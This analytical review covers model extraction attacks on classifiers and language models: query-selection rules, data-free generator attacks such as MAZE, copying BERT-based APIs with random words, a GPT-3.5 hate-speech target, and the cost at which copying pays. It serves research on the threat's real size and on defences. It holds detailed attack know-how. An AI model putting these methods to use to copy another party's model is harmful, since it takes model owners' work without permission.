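The uncertainty rule in these comparisons comes from Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), who introduced it to the extraction of text models in *ACTIVETHIEF*. They attacked every text classifier with the same general pool of about 89,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. The attacker sends the classifier a small random batch, trains a copy on the answers and runs the copy on the rest of the pool. The next batch consists of the texts on which the copy is least certain, as measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. They repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the copy from scratch each time. They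 also tried K-center, a rule for variety that repeatedly picks the text whose predicted probabilities lie furthest from those of any text already chosen.

| Task | Random, 10,000 | Uncertainty, 10,000 | K-center, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Uncertainty, 30,000 | K-center, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentences | 76.5% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| Film reviews, whole | 71.7% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
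| News topics | 74.5% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 86.0% |

Uncertainty selection beat random selection by less than two points at 10,000 queries and by one to three points at 30,000. These differences are hard to trust because, under random selection, agreement for whole reviews fell four points when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries.

Pretraining made far more difference than the selection rule. The text copies in *ACTIVETHIEF* learned word meanings from scratch. When Dai and colleagues applied the same uncertainty rule with pretrained BERT, they reached 72.6% on whole reviews with 320 queries, close to the 73.5% that Pal and colleagues got with 10,000. The target models and pool sizes differed, so the thirty-fold difference in queries is only a rough guide to the effect of pretraining.

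### Why an uncertain copy is a poor guide to relevance

Suppose the target sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the pool contains a sentence about a song's position in the charts. The copy has no basis for choosing either label and might give each a probability of 0.5, for a normalised entropy of 1. It might give a clearly negative review probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, for a normalised entropy of 0.29. Under the uncertainty rule, the attacker sends the sentence about the song and skips the review. Skipping the review may make sense if the copy already handles such reviews well, but the target's answer to the song sentence will do little to improve the copy on film reviews.

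A relevance filter would keep the review and drop the song in every round, because its score depends on the sentence and the description, not on what the copy has learned. The filter can therefore also waste queries on reviews that the copy would already classify correctly.

Answers to off-task text also depend heavily on chance, as the clothing classifiers' answers to random pixels did. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, trained five question-answering models on the same data, changing only the random seed. The average overlap score between the models' answers was 90.4 out of 100 on the task's own test questions and 53.0 on Wikipedia paragraphs paired with nonsense questions.

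The number of queries also affects which selection rule works best. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) finds that it is best to label typical examples when labels are few, and examples the model is uncertain about when labels are plentiful. One common explanation is that a neural network trained on very few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. The hate speech results fit this pattern, with the uncertainty rule 22.6 points behind MeaeQ at 191 queries and 2.3 points behind at 574.

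Some attacks combine several rules for choosing queries. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) first selects the inputs on which the copy is least certain, then a varied subset of these, and finally the inputs in that subset most like earlier queries that the copy still gets wrong. With 474 queries, it copied a classifier of BBC news articles that was 98.7% accurate. The copy reached 85.5% accuracy, against 79.3% for the best rival rule. The query pool was AG News, another news collection, so it was on-task before any selection began. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* argues more generally that much of the success credited to extraction comes from the data the attacker already had.

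Karmakar and Basu also copied a classifier of handwritten digits, and less relevant data worked better. They got 74% accuracy with 1,863 handwritten letters and 81% or 87% (the paper gives both figures) with 959 photographs of animals and vehicles. This may not count against relevance, because the classifier was a logistic regression, which even random inputs are enough to copy.

### One hundred queries to a graph network

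A graph neural network classifies items by their own features and their links to other items. For example, it might infer a physicist's field from their papers and co-authors. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, copied such networks with only 100 hard labels. In their main experiments, the attacker passes the data through a network with random, untrained weights, which gives similar items similar representations. The attacker then groups the items into 100 clusters, queries the item nearest the centre of each and trains a small classifier on the returned labels.

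The attacker's data came from the same source as the target's, so every possible query was relevant to the task, and any benefit from selection must come from something else. Choosing queries by cluster raised accuracy by 1.8 to 5.6 points over 100 random queries across five datasets. Other selection rules often did worse than choosing at random, for example on two co-author networks.

| Selection rule | Physics | Computer science |
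|---|---|---|
| Nearest to cluster centres | 91.2% | 78.4% |
| Herding (matches the average of the data) | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| Random | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| K-center | 77.3% | 54.5% |
| Highest entropy | 56.4% | 57.9% |

Choosing the most uncertain items lowered the physics score by almost 30 points. K-center, the most successful rule for text in *ACTIVETHIEF*, also did badly. Both results make sense if typical examples work best with a small query budget, since K-center selects items far from all the others. With few queries, the cluster method also covered more classes than random selection, which helps with the same kind of imbalance that affected the hate speech copies.

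Podhajski and colleagues say that an earlier method needed about 5,000 queries to reach similar accuracy on the physics data. That fifty-fold saving is hard to reconcile with their own results. In those results, an earlier method scored 90.6% with 100 queries, although it also received the target's internal representations, and training an entire network on 100 random queries gave 89.9%. Better selection does help, but the gain is much smaller than fifty-fold.

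### What the filter selects

Many of the sentences that passed the hate speech filter described hatred rather than expressing it. One was about a Nazi doctor's antisemitism, and another was about a newspaper that had spread fascist views. An encyclopaedia reports such views in neutral language, whereas the target model was trained on posts from a white supremacist forum. The film filter similarly kept reports of what critics had said, and the news filter kept a sentence about Brazil's plans for its navy in 1904.

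These sentences were still useful, but a copy trained on them could learn rules that differ from the target's. A hate speech classifier may label a historian's account of racism differently from a racist remark, and the copy needs examples of both to learn the difference. A high threshold, such as the 0.95 that Dai and colleagues used throughout, may also exclude borderline sentences, which would show most clearly where the target divides its classes.

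The wording of the descriptions may explain the largest gain. "This is a movie review" fits both positive and negative reviews. The description for the forum classifier, "This is a hate speech", fits only one of its two classes, the one that random Wikipedia sentences rarely produce. Filtering by this description therefore favored the rare class as well as relevant text. Dai and colleagues do not report how evenly the answers were divided after filtering, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain over random selection came from better balance.

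All the main targets were simulations. The closest to a commercial service was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Dai and colleagues instructed to act as a hate speech detector. With about 1,531 queries, their best copy agreed with it on 85.4% of test sentences, compared with 76.6% when the uncertainty rule chose the queries and 59.8% when they were chosen at random. These figures are the best of ten runs, so an attacker who makes only one run should expect lower agreement.

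The attacker in the experiments may also have had in-distribution examples that the query count doesn't include. Dai and colleagues chose the best version of each copy using a validation set, and the only validation sets they describe come from the targets' own data.

### Whether filtering is worth the computation

The attacker has to score the whole collection before sending the first query. The Wikipedia extract has about 103 million words, roughly four million sentences at 25 words each. Scoring them with BART-large would probably take a few hours on one graphics processor like the one Dai and colleagues used, and the attacker would have to repeat it for each new description. Clustering takes longer as the number of sentences kept, clusters or passes increases. Dai and colleagues set the number of passes at 300, so clustering 50,000 sentences into 500 clusters means 7.5 billion comparisons,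 which is still a modest amount of computation. The graph attack needed no such preparation and took between 6 and 23 seconds on an ordinary processor for the two datasets that Podhajski and colleagues timed.

However, filtering may save very little money. Krishna and colleagues priced 67,349 sentiment queries at $62.35, or about 93 cents per 1,000. At that rate, the 3,100 random queries needed for 100 rare answers would cost less than $3. They also found that random Wikipedia sentences work well in larger numbers. About 6,700 sentences produced a copy with 89.6% accuracy on the sentence-level film reviews, compared with 93.1% for the target, although that copy was larger than those of Dai and colleagues and was trained on soft labels. Filtering is mainly useful to an attacker who faces a strict limit on queries, or whose target gives one of its answers very rarely.

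### From classifiers to language models

Dai and colleagues tested only classification and left translation and summarisation for later. Relevance is harder to define for a general language model because it serves many tasks. *Let Them Steal* (2026) calls knowledge "task-critical" if training on questions and answers drawn from it clearly improves a model on the tasks in question, and describes it as having low transferability if the improvement is negligible. Knowledge of grammar, for instance, matters for correcting grammar but not for answering medical questions. This standard is stricter than resemblance to a description, but an attacker can apply it only after paying for some answers and training on them.

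Newer experiments on text are more informative about how to obtain queries than about relevance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, copied a language model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, using 1,000 queries for each of six methods. Ordinary training on answers to a fixed pool of questions gave an average accuracy of 61.1% on six tests. A method that generated its own queries from templates and follow-up questions gave 59.1%. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 left accuracy about the same with the fixed pool and lowered it with generated queries. The pool already contained the kinds of question that most of the tests used, and the smaller model was a capable assistant before the attack, so it may have had little to learn from either set of answers.

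## Extraction without any task data

The attackers described so far all had real inputs or an image generator already trained on real photographs. In 2020, two groups copied image classifiers without either, by training a network to generate queries during the attack (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, *MAZE*; Truong, Walls and colleagues, *Data-Free Model Extraction*). Their copies were accurate, but most of the attacks took between 2 million and 30 million queries. At a dollar per 1,000 images, 20 million queries would cost $20,000.

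### A generator that looks for disagreement

The attack trains two networks in turn. A generator turns random numbers into an image, which the attacker sends to the target, and the copy adjusts to match the target's answer. The generator then adjusts in the opposite direction, towards images on which copy and target disagree. With generator $G$, target $V$, copy $S$ and random numbers $z$, the two networks play the game

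$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[L\big(V(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\right]$$

where $L$ measures disagreement. An image that the copy already handles correctly would teach it little, so the generator keeps searching for the copy's mistakes.

Nothing in this game trains the generator to produce inputs like the task's own. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between the images their generator made late in the attack and real CIFAR-10 images. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a statistical model of real CIFAR-10 images assigned low probability to most of MAZE's queries.

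Both attacks require soft labels. Truong and colleagues measured disagreement between logits, which a service normally doesn't reveal. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit plus the same constant for every class, so they removed the constant by subtracting the average log probability over the classes. The result approximates the logits because the logits of the models they checked averaged almost exactly zero. Without the correction, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 73.2% accuracy instead of 88.1%.

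### Why the budgets run into the millions

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training normally computes this gradient by working backwards through the networks, but the attacker cannot see inside the target. Both groups therefore estimated it by querying an image $x$, and then querying it again after tiny shifts in $m$ random directions $u_i$:

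$$\hat\nabla L(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10) and $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries. Estimating the gradient for the generator's millions of weights would take far more queries, so both groups estimated it for the image and computed the rest of the gradient calculation exactly.

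In both attacks, the copy took five training steps for each step of the generator. MAZE used ten directions to estimate each gradient, so 11 of every 16 queries went to the generator. Truong and colleagues used one direction, which reduced this to 2 of every 7. An estimate from one direction is very rough, but following it still increases the disagreement between the copy and the target model. Their copy needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, accuracy never passed 20%.

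Gradient estimation accounts for only some of the queries. When gradients were estimated along one direction, about 14.3 million of the 20 million queries went directly to training the copy. Kariyappa and colleagues also ran MAZE with exact gradients, using access to the target's internals. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.8% at reduced budgets and hardly at all at 30 million queries. Most of the remaining queries are probably needed because the images have little to do with the task.

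### Generated queries against real images

Kariyappa and colleagues compared MAZE with an attacker who sent the training images of another standard dataset to the target model. Each of the datasets used this way has 50,000 or 60,000 images, so MAZE made about 500 or 600 times as many queries as this attacker.

| Target | Target accuracy | MAZE, 30 million queries | Real images from another dataset | Random pixels |
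|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.0% | 82.9% | 47.3% (handwritten digits) | 37.6% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% (CIFAR-10) | 77.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% (CIFAR-10) | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 82.6% (CIFAR-100) | 10.0% |

For copying a traffic-sign classifier, 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles worked better than the 30 million images MAZE generated. MAZE had its largest advantage on a clothing classifier, where the competing attack had only pictures of handwritten digits.

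Truong and colleagues ran a similar test with up to 50,000 different images from each source. Their generator attack had reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries and 95.2% on house numbers with 2 million.

| Source of the queries | CIFAR-10 target (95.5%) | House-number target (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own dataset | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Own dataset, five of the ten classes | not tested | 96.1% |
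| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | own dataset | 96.0% |
| House numbers | 66.6% | own dataset |
| Handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random pixels | 10.0% | 84.1% |

On CIFAR-10, 50,000 CIFAR-100 images gave a better copy than 20 million generated ones, so matched data reduced the number of queries at least 400-fold. The two CIFAR datasets share no classes, but their pictures come from the same larger collection. Pictures of house numbers worked much worse on the same target.

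The house-number target was easy to copy with almost any data. CIFAR-10 pictures, which are off-task, copied it as well as house numbers did and needed one-fortieth as many queries as the generator. The saving for this target came from using real images, and matching them to the task gave no measurable further benefit.

The 400-fold figure is approximate because the test with real images targeted a smaller, though equally accurate, network. Truong and colleagues also report the best result from several training settings. Kariyappa and colleagues used the same pair of datasets and got 82.6%, 11 points lower, so the outcome depends heavily on how the attacker trains the copy.

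### What one hundred real images replace

Kariyappa and colleagues then gave the attacker 100 random images from the target's training set, about 0.2% of the total. A third network, called a critic, learned to distinguish these from generated images. The generator was now trained to make images that the critic classified as real and that also caused disagreement. Training the critic required no queries. The table shows how many queries the attacker needed for a relative accuracy of 0.90.

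| Target | No real images | 100 real images | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | over 30 million | 2.5 million | over 12-fold |
| House numbers | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | 2-fold |
| Traffic signs | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3-fold |

Each real image therefore replaced about 290,000 queries for traffic signs, 200,000 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for house numbers. The traffic-sign task covers 43 kinds of sign, so the attacker had only two or three pictures of each on average.

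These ratios are coarse because Kariyappa and colleagues tried only seven query budgets between 0.625 million and 30 million. The true reduction for traffic signs could be anywhere from 16-fold to 48-fold. The clothing entry also conflicts with their main result, in which MAZE reached 0.91 with 30 million queries.

The images helped because they guided the generator. An older attack, which makes queries by slightly altering real images, also started with 100 images but reached a relative accuracy of only 0.13 to 0.69. Even with the critic, the attacker needed hundreds of thousands of queries or more, so 100 matched images are a poor substitute for a large matched collection.

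### How far later work has cut the budgets

Later attacks avoid estimating the target's gradients by training two or more copies at once. The generator is trained to produce images on which the copies disagree, and the attacker can measure this disagreement without querying the target. If two copies give different answers, at least one must differ from the target, so the image is worth sending. This method also works when the target returns only hard labels.

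*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) used two copies and trained the generator so that its images changed less from one round to the next. With hard labels, the CIFAR-10 copy reached about 75% accuracy after 2 million queries and 85.2% after 10 million. The CIFAR-100 copy reached only 56.4% after 10 million queries, compared with 77.3% for the target. *CaBaGe* (2024) reports a CIFAR-100 copy much closer to its target, at 76.0% compared with 77.5%, but it used soft labels.

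Nguyen and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker with no real images cannot measure the copy's accuracy, and so cannot tell when to stop or which version to keep. When they reran DisGUIDE, an attack from 2023, the copy was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% accurate after 8.8 million. Even a small labelled set of on-task images would help an attacker measure these swings.

The published accuracies are also hard to reproduce. Truong and colleagues got only 45.6% accuracy from MAZE on CIFAR-10, against a published 89.9%. Nguyen and colleagues got 59.1% from Truong and colleagues' method with 30 million queries, also against a published 89.9%. One difference was that Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the target's inputs to the generator's output range, because an attacker would rarely know the right range.

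The largest reductions came from replacing the untrained generator with a pretrained one. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images from class names and trained the copy on them before sending any queries. At that point the copy was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. Adding 5,000 hard labels raised its accuracy to 81.5%, though the paper also reports 87% for the same budget. Adding 200,000 raised it to 87.9%. Most of the copy's accuracy therefore came from the image generator. The target's answers contributed more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 45.5% without queries to 60.5% with 150,000.

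In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) searched Stable Diffusion's internal representation, without using class names, for images on which the target's predictions were uncertain. They then queried the target with groups of similar images. With hard labels, the CIFAR-10 copy agreed with the target on 41.5% of test images after 2,000 queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000.

Their comparison with older attacks is less convincing. They report 85.2% agreement for the method of Truong and colleagues after 100,000 queries, although Truong and colleagues themselves needed about 10 million to reach 85% accuracy. It is also unclear what guided the search in the hard-label tests, because the method looks for evenly spread probabilities and a hard label doesn't include any probabilities.

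| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Source of the images | Answers | Queries | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and colleagues | untrained generator | soft | 30 million | 89.9% |
| Truong and colleagues | untrained generator | soft | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | untrained generator | hard | 10 million | 85.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | pretrained generator, class names | hard | 200,000 | 87.9% |
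| Thesia and Suthar | pretrained generator | hard | 100,000 | 83.1% (agreement) |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | soft | 50,000 | 93.5% |

The target models differed, so small differences between rows mean little. But attackers who start with an untrained generator need millions of queries to make a good copy. Those who need only 100,000 or 200,000 make up for the missing task data with a model trained on a vast number of real photographs.

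### Copying text models with random words

For text, an attacker can start the copy from a pretrained model. Krishna and colleagues attacked four models built on BERT, starting each copy from the public version of BERT. One set of queries was random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and another was real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs, sometimes with a few words replaced. They estimated the cost of the attacks from Google's prices for similar services.

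| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Copy: random words | Copy: Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |
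| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not tested | 72.7% |

The third row gives overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. With hard labels, the copies trained on Wikipedia text lost only 0.1 points on sentiment and 0.7 on sentence pairs. Bird classifiers were much harder to copy this way.

In the first four rows, the number of queries equals the number of training examples the target had. Krishna and colleagues also varied the number of queries and trained models directly on part of the original data. Their results can be used to estimate how many off-task queries equal one real example.

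| Task | Real examples | Wikipedia queries for a similar score | Random-word queries for a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6,735 (90.4%) | 13,470 (90.6%) | 134,698 (90.5%) |
| Finding an answer | 8,760 (84.1) | 43,800 (83.8) | 437,995 (84.8) |
| Yes/no questions | 4,714 (69.9%) | 47,135 (69.8%) | failed |
| Sentence pairs | 39,270 (81.9%) | not reached with 3.9 million | not reached with 3.9 million |

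Copying a model with Wikipedia text took about two queries per real example for sentiment, five for finding answers and ten for yes/no questions. With random words, it took about 20 for sentiment and 50 for finding answers. For sentence pairs, even 100 off-task queries per real example were not enough.

The real examples had human labels instead of the target's answers, but this probably made little difference. When Krishna and colleagues trained a smaller question-answering model on the real questions, it scored 79.6 with human labels and 79.5 with the target's answers.

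### Why a pretrained copy can learn from nonsense

BERT already represents the meanings of words and the relations between them, and adapting it to a task typically adds a single layer. A BERT copy therefore starts with the same kind of advantage as an image copy with ImageNet weights. Krishna and colleagues tested how much this matters with the smaller question-answering model, whose only prior learning from general text came through ready-made word representations. It scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions, 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. A BERT copy lost only 4.5 points with Wikipedia queries.

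The copy could start from a different pretrained model than the target. XLNet, a stronger language model than BERT, scored 89.2 when trained on the BERT target's answers to Wikipedia queries, three points higher than the BERT copy.

The nonsense also had some of the structure of the task. To make a question, Krishna and colleagues took words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. Without the opening word and question mark, the copy's score with random words fell from 79.1 to 71.0. For sentence pairs, they made the second sentence by replacing three words in the first. When they paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the target almost never answered that one implied the other, and the copy reached only 52.0%. When they made the second sentence by shuffling the first, the target usually answered that one implied the other. They had to know what the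 task was to avoid these one-sided answers.

The amount of information in each answer also differs between tasks. A 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 possible passages, so an answer that selects one can convey up to 12 bits, whereas a yes or no conveys at most one. Krishna and colleagues suggest that random words failed on yes/no questions partly for this reason and partly because the target model was not very good at the task. Its accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 62.1% for always giving the more common answer. Sentiment classification also has only two answers, but a single word such as "awful" often determines which is correct, so a random string of words can still be informative.

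Much of the target's behaviour on nonsense is accidental. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models with different random seeds and found that they agreed even less on random words, where their average overlap was 41.2, than on Wikipedia text. Queries on which all five agreed produced better copies than queries on which they disagreed. The copies also matched the target better on real questions than on fresh nonsense (78.1 against 50.5 for the copy trained on random words). They had evidently learned the part of the target's behaviour that carries over to the task, but little of its other behaviour.

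### When unrelated outputs carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning with number sequences and attributed it to shared starting weights. It is an extreme case of learning from off-task outputs. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines the role of shared weights in a small digit classifier. The teacher and student each had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student trained only on 300,000 images of random pixels, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It still learned to classify digits somewhat, even though its digit outputs were never trained.

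In this experiment, both networks started from the same random weights, and their training had no other connection. The proposed explanation is that identical starting weights give the networks a common internal coordinate system. As the student's inner layers move towards the teacher's, its untrained digit outputs can use the change.

Language models can pass on traits without this condition, but *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than when teacher and student are the same model. The choice of data matters even when all of it looks irrelevant. Selecting examples by how strongly they favoured the trait, measured using the current student, had a larger effect than selecting them at random in all six combinations of model and trait.

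An attacker normally doesn't have a private model's starting weights, but if the owner adapted it from a public model, the attacker can start from the same one. In that case, the attacker might learn more from off-task answers than their subject suggests, but neither paper measures whether this would let the attacker copy a skill with fewer queries.

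## A share of the real data, including leaked business records

Attackers who have matched data will often have only some of it. Kariyappa and colleagues found that 100 real images could replace millions of generated queries. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues measured much larger shares and concluded that researchers often exaggerate the threat of extraction, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's.

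### What a tenth of the training set is worth

Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random share of the target's training inputs, from 0% to 50%, and had the target label them with full probabilities. They filled the rest of a fixed query budget with inputs from other sources. The budget equalled the size of the training set, which they treat as the upper limit for an efficient attack.

One target classified CIFAR-10 images. The other, trained on the text dataset MNLI, predicted whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The fillers for CIFAR-10 were random pixels, house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, and those for MNLI were random letters, random words and Wikipedia sentences. A separate test added 20 million images generated with Truong and colleagues' method.

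The table shows copies trained on the real inputs alone, with no filler.

| Share of the training inputs | CIFAR-10 images | Copy | Relative accuracy | MNLI sentence pairs | Copy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 79.21% | 0.83 | 39,270 | 77.85% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 92.09% | 0.96 | 196,351 | 81.94% | 0.98 |
| Target model | 50,000 | 95.54% | | 392,702 | 83.64% | |

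Raising the share of real data from 10% to 50% added almost 13 points on CIFAR-10 but only four on MNLI. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference. The MNLI target started from BERT, and copies in this kind of experiment usually do too, while the CIFAR-10 experiments followed Truong and colleagues, who trained their copies from scratch. For two easier tasks, recognizing house numbers and classifying the sentiment of film reviews, 5% of the training inputs was enough for a good copy. The size of the target made no visible difference when Shafran and colleagues tried three CIFAR-10 networks of similar accuracy.

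Filler helped most when the attacker had very few real images. It improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them. Some results also depended heavily on the kind of filler and the kind of answer.

| Real images | Rest of the budget | Copy, hard labels | Copy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49,500 images of random pixels | 26.4% | 47.2% |
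| 500 | 49,500 house numbers | 68.1% | 75.3% |
| 5,000 | 45,000 images of random pixels | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| 5,000 | none | not given | 79.2% |

An attacker with only 5,000 real images did better than one with 500 real images and 49,500 images of house numbers, while sending a tenth as many queries. The table also suggests that detailed answers matter more when the attacker has fewer real images. Soft labels added almost 21 points with 500 real images and random pixels, but about one point with 5,000 real images.

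The pattern was similar for three of the targets from *Knockoff Nets*, with ImageNet photographs as filler. These photographs helped considerably when the share of real data was low, especially for indoor scenes and everyday objects. For the bird classifier, which had about 6,000 training images, a 1% share is about 60 photographs for 200 species, so most species would have none.

### Why extra off-task queries add so little

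This is partly because there is little left to gain. With half the training images, the CIFAR-10 copy was 3.5 points behind its target, so a gain of 1.4 points closes about two-fifths of the gap, though it took 25,000 extra queries. When Shafran and colleagues varied the amount of filler, they found diminishing returns in most cases, and attackers with more real data gained least.

Off-task answers also seldom correct the errors that remain. A copy trained on 25,000 real pictures has probably already learned the general features it could get from unrelated photographs. It still makes mistakes on awkward cases, such as a cat that looks like a dog, and a picture of a house number is unlikely to fall near the boundary between cats and dogs.

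A short calculation shows how the balance changes with the share of real data. Let a share $a$ of the queries be real inputs and the rest off-task, and let $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_O$ be the copy's rates of disagreement with the target on fresh inputs of each kind. Its disagreement on the mixture is

$$\varepsilon_Q = a\,\varepsilon_T + (1-a)\,\varepsilon_O, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon_T \le \frac{\varepsilon_Q}{a}$$

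If half the queries are real and the copy disagrees with the target on 2% of the mixture, it disagrees on at most 4% of the task's inputs, whatever the off-task inputs were. If only 1% are real, the same calculation gives 200%, so it sets no limit. The attacker then has to rely on the target's off-task behaviour to indicate how it behaves on the task.

Shafran and colleagues add an argument from active learning, the study of how to train a model with few labels. If an attacker could copy a complex model with a few well-chosen queries, anyone should be able to train such a model by labeling a few well-chosen examples. The best active-learning methods they cite achieve much less, improving results on CIFAR-10 by up to 7% when 5% of the images have labels and by up to 5% when 10% do. Shafran and colleagues infer that when an attack reportedly needs only one or two thousand queries, its success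 is mostly due to the data the attacker started with. For text models, pretraining explains the low query counts at least as well.

### Making the off-task answers uninformative

Shafran and colleagues tested how far attackers rely on off-task answers by altering the targets so that these answers revealed almost nothing about the task. An altered target answers normally unless its confidence falls below a set level, in which case it returns a false answer that looks real.

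To produce the false answers, they first collected the target's usual outputs for each class and grouped that class's training inputs into five clusters. The altered target finds the cluster centre nearest to a query, swaps that cluster's class for another according to a fixed random rule, and draws an answer typical of the substitute class. Similar queries therefore get consistent answers, and an attacker who trains on those answers learns boundaries unrelated to the task.

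The copies became much less accurate, often no better than copies trained on the real inputs alone and sometimes worse. Accuracy fell more when the attacker had less real data. The copies had also learned some of the false boundaries, since they matched the false answers more often than the 10% expected from guessing. The change had less effect on MNLI when the filler was random words or Wikipedia sentences. This filler shares many common words with the real data, so the target was often confident about it and answered normally.

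The strictest versions of this test are hard to interpret, because the altered CIFAR-10 target also gave false answers to real images.

| Confidence required for a normal answer | Real images given false answers | Accuracy of the altered target |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

The attacker's real images went through the same check. A target is usually more confident about its own training images, so the attacker may have received fewer false answers than the table implies. But false answers to real images may still partly explain cases where a copy did worse than one trained on real inputs alone. The 75% threshold gives the cleanest comparison.

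Confidence was also a poor way to recognise off-task inputs. With its logits unchanged, the CIFAR-10 target gave more than 90% confidence to 59% of random-pixel images. Shafran and colleagues therefore halved the logits before converting them to probabilities, which makes every answer less confident, and the share fell to 0.00001%. They use the second figure to estimate how rarely a random image lands in the on-task region. But halving the logits changed only the scale of the scores, so neither figure is good evidence of how many random images resemble the task.

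The experiment establishes that off-task queries work only when the target's behaviour on them is connected with its behaviour on the task. The two are usually connected in an ordinary target, as the results for general photographs show. Shafran and colleagues present the altered target as a way to measure this connection, not as a defence.

### The price at which copying stops paying

Shafran and colleagues count an attack as worthwhile if it costs less than building the model honestly. They price both sides in the same way, as the number of data points times the cost of labelling and collecting each one. The attacker saves money when

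$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) < n\,(p + c)$$

where $n$ is the number of points, $p$ the price of a label and $c$ the price of collecting a point, and the subscript marks the attacker's figures. The attacker's label price is the charge for one query.

Their example is CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images. At 2024 prices, Amazon's labelling service would have charged four cents an image, or $2,400, and Google's would have charged $2,000 in total. They count collection as free, because anyone can gather such pictures from the web. An attacker who sends 20 million generated images then breaks even at

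$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00012$$

per query, or 12 cents per 1,000. One who sends only 3,000 real images breaks even at $2,400 / 3,000 = $0.80 per query. (Their text attributes the $2,400 to Google. With Google's actual total, the two prices would be $0.0001 and $0.67.)

The Emotion API's original price was just under the lower limit, and its later price, $1 per 1,000 images, was far above it. The table below uses the later price. The accuracy for 20 million queries comes from Truong and colleagues, and the last column gives the cost of buying labels from Amazon for the same images.

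| Queries | Accuracy of the copy | Break-even price per query | Cost at $1 per 1,000 | Cost of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 real images | below 79% | $0.80 | $3 | $120 |
| 5,000 real images | 79.2% | $0.48 | $5 | $200 |
| 25,000 real images | 92.1% | $0.096 | $25 | $1,000 |
| 20 million generated images | 88.1% | $0.00012 | $20,000 | not applicable |

The $0.80 limit is too high. It compares the cost of a target that is 95.5% accurate with the cost of a copy made from 3,000 images, which must be less accurate than the 79.2% reached with 5,000. It also leaves out the option of having people label the 3,000 images for four cents each. No attacker would pay the target more than that per query unless its answers were better than human labels, so the limit falls to $0.04, whatever the owner originally spent. At a dollar per 1,000 queries, though, the target is still 40 times cheaper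 than the labelling service.

The sums leave out the costs of filtering, storage and training. Filtering takes computing time and sometimes a person who can tell relevant records from irrelevant ones. Storage costs are trivial for small pictures but not for medical scans or bulk business files. Both attacks require training a model, but an attack with millions of generated queries also requires training a generator and processing every answer, so its computing bill is much higher.

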